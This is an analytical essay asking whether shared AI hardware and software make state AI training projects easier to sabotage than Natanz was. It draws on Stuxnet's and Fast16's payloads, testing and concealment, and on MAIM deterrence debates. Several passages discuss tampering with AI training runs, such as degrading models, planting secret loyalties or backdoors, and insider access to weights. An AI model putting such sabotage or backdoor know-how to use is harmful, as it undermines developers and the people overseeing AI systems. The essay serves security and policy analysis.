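# Standard AI clusters and custom-built Natanz: does shared hardware and software make sabotage easier?

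## What is being compared, and why it matters

Natanz is a uranium enrichment plant in central Iran and the target of Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. Stuxnet is the standard example of a target-specific attack, meaning a cyberattack designed to have a chosen effect in one facility and little or none elsewhere. The worm reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges (*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2025), and its makers needed close knowledge of the plant to build it. An AI training project looks like a different sort of target, because its developers mostly buy or rent chips that many other firms also use, and much of their software is free to download. Does this make a state's AI training project an easier target for a tailored cyberattack than Natanz was?

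### Centrifuges and graphics processors

Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. At Natanz, operators feed uranium gas into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, so the gas near the center is slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge does very little, so the operators connect many of them in a series of stages called a cascade. Each stage sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Industrial controllers, small dedicated computers that run equipment such as valves and motors, keep the process steady. Centrifuges are delicate, and an attacker who can make the controllers send the wrong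 commands can break them.

A GPU cluster consists of thousands of graphics processors, or similar AI chips, that work as one machine over a fast network. During a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model, the cluster repeats one short cycle an enormous number of times. In the simplest arrangement every chip holds a full copy of the model's weights $w$, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, and reads a different slice of the training data. Chip $i$ works out a gradient $g_i$, which shows how the model's error on that slice varies with each weight. The $N$ chips then pool their gradients over the network and all apply the same update,

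$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N}{N},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then the next cycle begins. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers also split the model itself across many of them. Chips that work in lockstep have to wait for one another, and a single faulty one can stall the rest. Developers therefore save checkpoints at intervals: copies of the model in training, from which work can resume after a fault.

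Three pieces of shared software come up often in this subject. CUDA, the lowest layer, is Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. NCCL is Nvidia's library for exchanging data among GPUs, including in the pooling step above, and its code is public in Nvidia's *NCCL* repository. PyTorch, the top layer, is the open-source framework developers use to write and train most AI models. Nvidia lists it among the frameworks that have NCCL built in.

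*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes separate data center zones for computing, data storage and outside access. It does not cover the equipment that runs the building's power and cooling, which is left to a companion effort. That equipment is the nearest thing in an AI data center to the controllers at Natanz. The argument about standard AI parts is mostly about the computing zone, which contains the chips, the network and the three software layers.

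### Access, payload and testing

An operation like Stuxnet involves several kinds of work, and shared hardware and software may help with one and not another. Access means getting code into the target's systems. The payload is the part of the operation that produces the intended effect once inside. Testing means rehearsing the operation on a test bed, which is a copy of all or part of the target.

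Standard software could make access easier if AI clusters form a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. But much of what keeps an intruder out is local, such as who has an account, which machines connect to the outside, and whom the company hires. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI models against hidden tampering, notes that junior researchers and engineers who work on training have access to the training pipelines, the data and the model weights. A spy in such a job would have that access even if the company didn't use standard software such as PyTorch.

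The same paper ranks payloads for attacks on AI models from easier to harder. Degrading a model's capabilities, reliability or computational efficiency is toward the easier end, and building in a sophisticated secret loyalty is at the harder end. Evidence for the harder kind is thin. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* nobody has established that this sort of tampering is feasible in practice, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it. For the easier kind, the question is how much the attacker must know about a particular training run, because two developers with identical chips can train quite different models on different data, with different settings.

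Standard parts at first seem to help an attacker most with testing, because the attacker can buy, rent or download the same ones to build a copy of the target. The accuracy of that copy depends on how much of the real cluster consists of standard parts. Even a perfect replica would not give the attacker access to the original.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The answer bears on a proposal for keeping the peace between great powers, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with the Mutual Assured Destruction of nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and Hendrycks and Khoja restated and defended it later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such a system might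 be able to dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it finished, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the prospect of sabotage could hold all sides back.

*Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is that the deterring state's capability is credible. A threat to sabotage training runs is weak if each target takes a Stuxnet-sized effort that may fail anyway, and much stronger if one tool would work against most clusters.

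In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence hold and argue that AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, visibility of the threat, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of the rules. They mark others as uncertain, including whether an attack would succeed. They argue that cyberattacks alone may not stop AI development, and that a developer can rebuild a wrecked data center or move the training to another site. They also think that fear of the response could deter the saboteur. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a state that launches a cyberattack on an American AI project may risk nuclear war.

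The objections from RAND, the American policy research organization, are more about military practicalities. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the case that he and two RAND colleagues made in an earlier essay. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, in part because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal allows. Mazarr also argues that two powers watching each other for an ill-defined moment of danger would live with a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

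The number of targets is mainly an objection to missiles. It would be a weaker objection to code that worked in many similar clusters, so standard parts could matter to the argument. But the objection about intelligence applies to covert operations at least as much as to open ones.

In their reply of September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but MAIM relies on preemption, so it does not matter whether a retaliatory force would survive or whether the victim can prove who attacked. Their proposed red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors. They write that states can already sabotage frontier AI projects because the hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centers too large and hot to hide underground easily, security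 at most AI labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take time and effort that a developer in a race does not want to spend.

Those facts make a project easy to find, spy on, bomb or deprive of chips. Only the point about lax security is directly relevant to whether hostile code could spoil a training run, because it concerns access. The reply contains very little about payloads.

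In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, about a 60 percent chance that it would then resort to sabotage, and about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that such dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. This covers every form of sabotage on Delaney's escalation ladder, which has cyberattacks on training runs and data centers at the bottom and assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear detonations above them.

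The six-month bar is high for a cyberattack. When a training run crashes, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. To meet the bar, a payload would have to crash runs repeatedly or damage something that is slow to replace. Delaney suggests that an attacker might also plant malicious code in a rival's model, or only claim to have done so, leaving the rival unable to trust its own system for military work. Cyberattacks are still the option states are most likely to use. Delaney notes that they are already normal between states, while missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current practice. States also have reason to keep an attack secret. *AI Integrity* rates them as the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI models, and attributes their restraint to the risk of being identified, which could lead to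 diplomatic consequences and retaliation.

Governments that reject the proposal also need the answer. Mazarr wants mutual restraint and a more resilient AI sector, with dispersed and hardened facilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first. If shared components are a common weak point, spreading them over more buildings protects against drones but less so against malicious code.

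Attacks in 2026 have shown that data centers can be wrecked by force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), by Connor Martin, recounts the main cases. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. By September, Amazon had concluded that it could not restore the data and resources that existed only at two of these sites, though most customers had moved their operations elsewhere. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of Yandex, the Russian internet company, including supercomputers that run on Nvidia chips Russia cannot easily replace. A few days later, Ukraine hit an unfinished data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Martin stresses that data centers are big, fixed in place and hard to hide.

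TRENDS's *Has Iran Exposed Everything?* describes the March attack as Stuxnet in reverse. Stuxnet used code to break physical machines, while the drones used physical force to disable digital systems. The drone crews needed a location, so standard parts and the tenants' choice of framework and version made no difference to them. Standardization can matter only for covert cyber operations, where the attacker has to get in, stay unnoticed for a while and interfere with a system that somebody else configured.

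### Two positions on standard parts

One position is that standardization makes an AI project much easier to sabotage than Natanz. Stuxnet's makers had to learn about a plant whose arrangement of equipment existed in few places, and they needed a physical copy of it to test on. An attacker interested in AI can get the same chips, CUDA, NCCL and PyTorch that the target uses and study them for as long as necessary, mostly legally and without attracting attention. This work can begin before the attacker has chosen a target. If AI clusters are similar enough, one tool might work against several, so the attacker would spend less money and gather less intelligence per target.

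The opposing view is that the shared parts reveal the least about a frontier cluster. Leading developers add a great deal of software and hardware that they build for their own use and that is not publicly available. They also replace chips, reconfigure networks and rewrite code at a pace that would be unworkable in an enrichment plant, so intelligence about a cluster may go out of date quickly. An operation that takes a year or more to prepare could arrive at a cluster that no longer matches the plan. On this view, a successful rehearsal on rented chips is weak evidence about what the same tool would do inside a private system that the attacker has never seen.

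## What Stuxnet's makers had to know about Natanz

Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged making Stuxnet. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011), a New York Times report, describes Stuxnet as a joint project of the two countries and relies mostly on anonymous officials and experts. Analysts have had to infer what the makers knew about the plant from the code, Iranian television footage and the reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors visit Natanz. The most detailed attempt is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial controllers who was among the first people to decode the worm.

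### Parts that others had too

Much of the equipment at Natanz was ordinary. According to Langner, two models of Siemens controller ran the cascades. The S7-417 operated valves and pressure sensors, and the smaller S7-315 set the speed of the centrifuges. Siemens sells its controllers to factories worldwide, and engineers program them from Windows laptops. Langner also identifies commercial pressure sensors, though some may be copies. In 2008 Siemens and the US Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory studied the weaknesses of a widely used Siemens control system and presented 62 pages of findings at a conference in Chicago. Siemens called this routine work to protect its products. Broad and colleagues point out that it also gave the laboratory the chance to find holes that Stuxnet exploited a year later.

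The standard parts helped the makers most in gaining access. The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet exploited several previously unknown flaws in Windows, and those exploits would have worked on Windows computers anywhere. The worm reached roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, mainly, according to Langner, because contractors who worked at Natanz carried infected laptops to their other clients. It did little harm on those machines because the payload stayed dormant unless it found a particular arrangement of controllers and equipment that seems to exist only in a centrifuge plant.

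The centrifuge was not unique to Iran either. The IR-1, the model at Natanz, goes back to a European design that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan took it to Pakistan, which built it as the P-1, and later sold P-1s illegally to Iran, Libya and North Korea. When Libya gave up its nuclear program in late 2003, the United States got a stock of them, so by 2004 at least one state that wanted to stop the Iranian program had the machine.

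Khan also supplied the basic cascade layout of 164 centrifuges in four lines and 43 columns, with eight places left empty. It resembles the Pakistani layout, so even this feature, which analysts often treat as distinctive to Natanz, was partly imported.

### What was particular to Natanz

The 164 centrifuges formed 15 stages of unequal size. The most gas flows through the stage where fresh uranium enters, so that stage needs the most machines working side by side, and the stages get narrower toward both ends. In the order in which Stuxnet's code lists them, the stages held

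$$2,\ 2,\ 4,\ 6,\ 8,\ 10,\ 12,\ 16,\ 20,\ 24,\ 20,\ 16,\ 12,\ 8,\ 4$$

centrifuges, with the feed entering at the tenth. Engineers can calculate the best shape for a cascade once they know the number of stages and a few physical values. Gholam Reza Aqazadeh, then the head of Iran's nuclear program, gave the number of stages in a television interview in 2006. The Langner Group's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) compares the shape that scientists calculated from the interview with a table in the attack code. The two largely match once the order of the stages is reversed.

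The plant's Cascade Protection System was much more unusual. IR-1 centrifuges break often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the IAEA who put normal losses at up to 10 percent a year. Iran therefore fitted every centrifuge with a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When a centrifuge starts to shake, the valves cut it off from the piping, and engineers can replace it while the others keep running.

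That fix created a new problem. If several machines in one stage are offline at once, the gas pressure in that stage rises, and centrifuges tolerate very little pressure. So Iran added an exhaust valve to each stage. When the pressure reading goes too high, a controller opens the valve and releases the excess gas into a dump system. Every enrichment cascade has a dump system for emergencies, but Iran used its own during normal production. Langner thinks Iran worked out this arrangement itself, probably between 2003 and 2006. Pakistan may never have needed it, and the control technology did not exist when Pakistan was building its plants. Langner finds no valves in a photograph of an original cascade by Urenco, the European enrichment company whose design Khan copied. The hall at Natanz is full of cables and sensors.

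Iran's operators monitored the protection system through software that also seems to have been made for the plant. Langner found no vendor's logo on the screens, and the crude pop-up boxes and inconsistent symbols suggest that its developers had little experience with such software. It is unclear who they were, since Iran had good reason to use trusted domestic developers, but the labels are in English and the dates follow the American format.

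This custom software did little to protect the plant, because Stuxnet manipulated the Siemens controllers beneath it and the screens displayed whatever data the controllers sent. Stuxnet's makers could therefore largely ignore the custom software, the only part of the control system that nobody outside Iran could buy.

### The pressure payload

Stuxnet had two payloads, both designed to break the centrifuges' rotors, the tubes that spin inside them. The first to appear worked through gas pressure. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 study by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues from the security company Symantec, traces it to a version submitted to a public malware scanning service in November 2007. The operators had registered servers for that version as early as November 2005.

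The payload sabotaged the plant through its own protection system. It shut the isolation valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of six cascades while fresh gas kept flowing in. The exhaust valves, which should have released the extra pressure, stayed closed. Meanwhile, operators in the control room saw recorded readings from normal operation.

A centrifuge runs at close to a vacuum. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) puts the normal gas pressure at the rotor wall at perhaps 20 to 30 torr, compared with 760 torr for the atmosphere. At room temperature the uranium gas turns solid at about 130 torr. The attack ended if pressure near the feed reached five times its usual value, which would bring the gas at the wall to roughly 100 to 150 torr. Solid uranium on a fast-spinning rotor could unbalance or overload it. Langner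 doubts the makers wanted to go that far, because the payload monitored the centrifuges closely and could stop early. He thinks they wanted to put extra stress on the rotors so that many would fail later, when nobody would link the breakages to a single event.

Stuxnet's makers needed many local facts to build this payload. They had to know which valves belonged to which centrifuge and stage, and which stage received the feed, because they left that stage open. They also had to know that Iran had added exhaust valves, which an engineer familiar only with Pakistani or European plants would have had no reason to expect, and that separate pressure controllers governed those valves. McDonald and colleagues found that the code also checked for device names that followed the plant's own conventions, including its numbering of cascade halls. It then waited until the cascades had been running for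 weeks and had reached a steady state. Langner writes that whoever supplied this information may also know personal details about the local head of engineering.

Analysts have disagreed about how the plant was built, even with Stuxnet's code to study. McDonald and colleagues at Symantec read one set of valves as controls on the flow of gas into and out of each stage. The Langner Group replied that the first fifteen were relief valves for excess pressure, citing a control room screen from 2010. An attacker with less information than Symantec had would have been guessing about a safety feature that could defeat the whole attack.

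### The speed payload

The version of Stuxnet that most people have heard of appeared in 2009 and attacked rotor speed. Each centrifuge has its own motor, and a frequency converter, a programmable power supply, sets how fast the motor turns. The speed of the rotor wall is

$$v = \pi d f,$$

where $d$ is the rotor's diameter and $f$ the number of turns per second. Albright and colleagues give 1,064 turns per second as the IR-1's nominal speed, which moves the wall at 334 meters per second. Those figures imply a rotor about 10 centimeters wide. Stuxnet ordered 1,410 turns per second, or 443 meters per second, and the aluminum rotor can stand a maximum of about 440 to 450.

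The order to speed up lasted fifteen minutes, so the rotors may not have reached the target speed. About a month later, the payload commanded the converters to slow the centrifuges almost to a stop and then bring them back up, over fifty minutes. An IR-1 normally spins faster than certain speeds at which it vibrates badly. The rotor has to pass through those speeds as it slows down and again as it speeds up, and it can break each time.

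To do this, the makers needed to know the rotor's normal speed and breaking point, but not how the stages fitted together. Khan had given the normal speed in a confession in 2004, and the breaking point can be calculated from the tube's metal and dimensions. An official close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that Iran often ran its centrifuges more slowly, at 1,007 turns per second, to reduce breakages. If so, the makers had the design speed rather than the speed the operators used. That error would probably have mattered little, because the payload was meant to push rotors far outside their normal range.

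Information about the converters was harder to get. The code acted only if it found enough units from two manufacturers, Fararo Paya of Iran and Vacon of Finland. Iran had declared much of its centrifuge equipment to the IAEA, but not the source or type of its converters, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had either make. They conclude that if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's makers used information that the inspectors did not have. Iran had also bought converters from German and Turkish companies and changed suppliers several times. One of the plant's large halls showed no obvious damage, possibly because its converters differed from those in the code, so accurate information about one hall may not have applied to another.

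### Why the pressure payload was harder

Langner judges the pressure payload's code to be about ten times as complex as the speed payload's. The pressure payload took complete control of the larger Siemens controller, fed the plant's own program false readings while it kept running, and interfered with the attached pressure equipment. Any oversight could have made it ineffective, or crashed a controller and alerted the engineers. The speed payload simply suspended the plant's normal program for up to an hour.

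News coverage tended to blend Stuxnet's pressure and speed payloads. Broad and colleagues describe centrifuges spinning out of control while operators watch a recording of normal readings, but Langner says only the pressure payload replayed recordings. The speed payload didn't need to, because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation and the display kept showing the last value held in the controller's memory. He adds that engineers in the hall could still have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their headsets.

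The early version spread only through infected Siemens project files, so somebody had to get it close to the right engineers. The later version used a more elaborate method, exploiting flaws in Windows to spread further on its own. Langner suspects the makers changed the method because they had lost a route to trusted staff, or because outside contractors had installed the speed controls. Both explanations are guesses, but it is clear enough that the later version needed less knowledge of the plant and more knowledge of Windows.

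The main plant facts, with the payload that depended on each, were these:

| Plant fact | Payload | Could an outsider learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| 164 centrifuges in 15 stages | Pressure | Yes, mostly. The layout came from Khan, and Aqazadeh gave the number of stages on television |
| Valves and pressure controllers of the protection system | Pressure | In part, from control room footage of 2008 and later |
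| Normal speed and breaking speed of the rotor | Speed | Yes |
| Makes of frequency converter | Speed | Not from the IAEA, which did not know them |
| Models of Siemens controller | Both | Not easily. Iran hid them even from inspectors |

Iran was eager to show off the plant's design, which Langner had expected to be top secret. Photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 include control room screens, and later television footage shows much of the piping. These images helped Langner explain the attack, but the pressure payload was already in circulation by November 2007, so its makers must have learned about the valves in some other way. Langner argues that they could not have done so just by studying network traffic and computer settings at the plant. He suspects that they drew on the agencies that had earlier slipped faulty mechanical and electrical parts into Iran's supply chain.

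### Testing on real centrifuges

A laboratory needed only a few Siemens controllers to test whether the code ran, and Langner's small company did roughly that when it analyzed the worm. Those controllers alone could not show what the code would do to a centrifuge.

Langner infers from the code that the makers also had a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. He argues that the attack was too complicated for anyone to expect it to work untested, and that changes in pressure or speed affect empty centrifuges quite differently from full ones. He cites no witness. The inference is stronger for the pressure payload, where the gas itself does the damage, than for the speed payload, where a rotor can fail because it spins too fast.

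The Times cited intelligence and military experts who said that Israel ran centrifuges "virtually identical" to those at Natanz at Dimona, the center of its undeclared nuclear weapons program, and tested Stuxnet on them. The central claim comes from one American expert on nuclear intelligence who spoke anonymously. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli bomb, spoke on the record but had "no specific knowledge" of any Israeli role in Stuxnet. His sources said that Israel had mastered the P-1 centrifuge with great difficulty. *CNS Expert Cited by NY Times, Others on Israel-Iran Nuclear Rivalry*, a notice from the Monterey Institute, where Cohen worked, described the operation in the article as speculated upon but not officially confirmed.

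The Langner Group (2010) wrote at the end of December, two weeks before the newspaper article, that Stuxnet's makers presumably had a mock-up, so its inference does not simply repeat the newspaper's report. The two are separate pieces of evidence for a test bed, though neither proves there was one.

According to the article, Dimona took on its testing role "over the past two years", which means from about the start of 2009. That is early enough for the speed payload, but the pressure payload had already been in circulation for more than a year. If the makers rehearsed the pressure payload on real machines, they did so earlier or somewhere else, possibly in Tennessee. The P-1s from Libya went to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory there, and in early 2004 experts assembled by the CIA called for a secret plant to study the machines' weaknesses. Nuclear experts told the Times that the resulting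 plant may also have helped test Stuxnet.

Besides P-1 centrifuges, Stuxnet's makers needed people who could run such bad machines well enough to learn how they break, a skill that had taken Iran many years to acquire. When Oak Ridge sent some P-1s to Britain for a joint testing program, the British could not get them to spin properly. "They failed hopelessly," one expert recalled. None of the public accounts establishes whether any test bed copied Iran's full cascade, with its 15 stages and odd exhaust valves. A row of P-1s would have been enough for much of the work on speed, but the makers would have needed something much closer to the real arrangement for the pressure payload.

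### When the plant changed

Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* dates Iran's first 164-machine IR-1 cascade to March 2006. Langner reports that Iran kept the layout of 164 machines in 15 stages until 2012, then changed the numbers of machines and stages. He mentions cascades of 174 machines. A control screen from 2012 shows valves in the piping below the stages that would let operators cut off the first or last few stages. Earlier cascades had welded pipes, so changing their shape took major plumbing work that inspectors would probably have noticed. Langner worries about the valves because shorter cascades make weapons-grade uranium faster. At Fordow, Iran's other enrichment site, some cascades had 17 stages, according to an analysis quoted in the Iran Times.

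Each of these changes would have made the pressure payload useless, because its instructions referred to particular centrifuges in particular stages and would not have matched a cascade with another shape. Langner thinks the makers must have foreseen this. McDonald and colleagues found that the code checked the plant's configuration again whenever engineers loaded a new program onto a controller, so the makers had at least prepared for the possibility that the plant had changed since they studied it.

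The makers' knowledge of the cascade layout stayed accurate for about six years, partly because Iran had to cut and weld pipe to change the layout. Its eventual expiry did not decide the operation's outcome, because the makers had set the early version to stop spreading in July 2009, about three years before the layout changed, and they replaced its payload for other reasons. Industrial controllers also tend to stay in service for a long time. The speed payload would probably have survived a change in the number of stages, because it commanded a cascade's motors without regard to stage. A new batch of converters from another supplier could have stopped it.

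### Damage and the cost of hiding it

The usual figure of 1,000 ruined centrifuges is an inference. Albright and colleagues counted about that many that Iran took out of service and replaced in late 2009 or early 2010, slightly over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. The Times puts the number at 984, or six cascades of 164, and says the worm wiped out roughly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, though it may have counted only the machines in use. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but list others, such as a bad batch of parts. Langner says nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected. The evidence on the pressure payload is even weaker. Up to 20 percent of centrifuges crashed in the plant's early days, which is close to the damage the Institute for Science and International Security calculated the attack could do, but incompetent operators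 could have caused the same number of crashes.

It is also unclear how much Stuxnet slowed Iran down. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose while Iran was replacing the centrifuges. A draft report from the same institute, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), says that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. Langner estimates that it set Iran back two years. Meir Dagan, the outgoing head of Israel's intelligence agency, said in early 2011 that technical difficulties could delay an Iranian bomb until 2015, but he did not attribute them to Stuxnet.

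Langner suggests that the makers may not have tried to do more damage because it would have gained them little. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock. He estimates that destroying every running machine at once would have set Iran back no more than the same two years, and it would have exposed the attack. A slow campaign of breakages caused as long a delay and left the engineers doubting their own competence.

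Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. No published accounts support this personal estimate, but the design of the pressure payload makes it plausible, since the faked readings, the careful monitoring and the limits on how much it destroyed at once all helped hide the attack. Much of the local knowledge served the same purpose. The makers had to know what a rotor could stand in order to break it, but they also had to know what the operators expected to see and how often machines normally failed, so that the breakage would look like bad luck. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered could manage without much of that knowledge, and Langner expects such attackers to prefer standardized targets such as power stations.

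Natanz was custom-built mainly in how its parts were arranged. The controllers and laptops were commercial products, and several countries had the centrifuge, the P-1. The monitoring software was Iran's own, but Stuxnet bypassed it. Natanz was unique in how its valves, stages and controllers worked together, and in the crude protection system that Iran built because its centrifuges kept breaking. With a P-1, a few Siemens controllers and a list of Iran's frequency converters, an attacker could have developed something like the speed payload. The pressure payload also required a plan of the valves.

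## Fast16: sabotage of off-the-shelf simulation software

Fast16 is malware from about 2005 that falsified the results of physics simulations. Like Stuxnet, it was aimed at a specific target, but it interfered with commercial software that engineers in many countries used for ordinary work such as modeling car crashes. It is a closer precedent than Stuxnet for an attack on an AI project because its makers could study the same programs their targets used, much as an attacker today can download PyTorch.

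SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, released the first public analysis, *fast16* (2026), in April. Symantec followed in May with *Fast16*, produced with Carbon Black, another security brand under the same owner. *Fast16* concluded that the malware spoiled simulations of nuclear weapons.

### Discovery

The name fast16 surfaced in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the tools let NSA operators who had broken into a computer check whether other hackers were already inside. It came with a list of suspicious file names and an instruction for each, such as to pull back. The instruction for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

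Someone uploaded a sample of Fast16 to VirusTotal, a public malware scanning service, in October 2017. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019 but could not work out its purpose, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day. According to Fountain and Beras's NPR podcast episode *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, SentinelOne wanted to know whether AI models could work it out, so Guerrero-Saade's colleague Vitaly Kamluk first spent two weeks taking the code apart by hand to have an answer to compare with theirs. The models agreed with Kamluk that the code interfered with high-precision arithmetic. By then the file had been on VirusTotal for more than eight years, and only one antivirus engine there flagged it as malicious.

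### What the malware did

Fast16 had two main parts, with build dates of July and August 2005. One was a driver, a program that runs deep inside Windows. It waited for certain simulation software to start, then altered the software's instructions in the computer's memory. The other was a carrier program that installed the driver and spread it.

Symantec found that the driver falsified results only when a user ran a full-scale simulation of a detonation, the simulation used one of a few mathematical models of high explosives, and the simulated material reached a density that uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion. In an implosion weapon, explosives packed around a uranium core squeeze it until a runaway chain reaction can start, and designers use simulations to find out whether the squeeze is strong enough. A car crash simulation on the same infected computer would have given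 correct results.

The carrier copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network, so that anyone who checked a result by rerunning the simulation on another of those machines would get the same wrong answer. It did not spread beyond that network. According to SentinelLABS, it relied on Windows' own administration features and on weak passwords, and it did not install itself where it detected any of 18 security products. Standard software thus helped the makers move around inside the network. Nobody has publicly explained how they first got in.

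It is also unclear what the engineers saw. Zero Day reports that the pressure in the core would have looked too low, so the engineers would have wrongly concluded that their design had failed. In Symantec's tests, the tampered simulation compressed the material more than a correct one would, which could make a design look better than it was. Symantec leaves open whether users got false failures, false successes or just strange numbers. It adds that an expert might have noticed the tampering, because the malware changed single output values, which then no longer fitted the rest of the model.

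### A target that was for sale

LS-DYNA, the only program named in both analyses, began at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the 1970s and became a commercial product in the 1980s. Car makers, aerospace companies and military researchers use it to model crashes, explosions and other violent events. AUTODYN, which Symantec identifies as the second target, does similar work. A state could license either program to study it.

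This made the payload much easier to test than Stuxnet's, which probably required real centrifuges. The result of a simulation depends only on the program, the input and the computer. With a licensed copy and an ordinary PC, fast16's makers could have run a weapon-like problem with and without the malware and compared the answers as often as they liked. No public account describes how they tested it, but Symantec's researchers ran a version of this experiment 20 years later without help from the makers or the victims.

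Fast16's makers still needed rare knowledge. Symantec stresses that they understood which models of high explosives matter in weapon design and how particular compilers, the tools that turn source code into a running program, arrange the finished code. A software license also did not give them the weapon design that the engineers were simulating, so they had to guess it or find it out. Symantec found that the tampering differed between versions of the software, and suggests that the makers fitted it to the simulations the engineers were running at the time. If that is right, somebody was supplying them with information about the design work as well as the software.

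Fast16's makers could probably learn easily which programs to attack. David Albright, the physicist whose institute studied the damage at Natanz, told Zero Day that academic publications show both programs in use in Iran in the years when fast16 would have been active. That does not prove that the makers learned it from publications, since papers often appear well after the work they describe, but engineers give away this sort of fact without thinking. They are much less likely to publish the exact build installed on a particular computer.

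Software can also become harder to get as it ages. To confirm what fast16 did, Guerrero-Saade needed a version of LS-DYNA from about 20 years ago, and told Fountain and Beras that "you can't just buy it". Fast16's makers did not have this problem in 2005, when the versions they cared about were recent.

### Keeping up with new versions

A new build of a program may have the same calculation in a different place in the file, or as a slightly different sequence of machine instructions. Fast16's driver recognized its targets by such sequences. It carried 101 rules, most of which matched a short pattern of code and either recorded a location or redirected the program to the malware's own instructions. Some patterns had gaps, so one rule could match several slightly different forms of the same code. SentinelLABS ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period, and very few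 files matched more than one rule.

Symantec sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, an average of ten or eleven rules per build. The makers' understanding of uranium and explosives would have carried over from one build to the next, but for each new build they had to get a copy, find the right calculations again and write new rules. Once they had the copy, they could do the rest at a desk, without spying. It is impossible to say how long this took.

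Symantec noticed that a group for an older build comes after a group for a newer one. Its researchers suggest that the engineers got odd results, blamed the new version and went back to the older one, and that Fast16's makers then added support for it. Vikram Thakur, Symantec's technical director, told Zero Day that the makers seem to have added versions to match what the engineers were using at the time. That would mean the makers had a continuing source of intelligence in or close to the target that reported version changes.

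If so, the makers' information went out of date because of their own sabotage. An attack that works by making people distrust their results also gives them a reason to change their software, and the attacker then has to find out what they changed it to.

The evidence for this is thin, and Symantec itself calls it anecdotal. It assumes that the order of the groups in the code matches the order in which the makers wrote them. Even then, the explanation could instead be that a second team of engineers used the older build all along, or that the makers had trouble getting a copy of it. Researchers know of only one sample of fast16, so they cannot compare earlier and later editions to see which rules came first.

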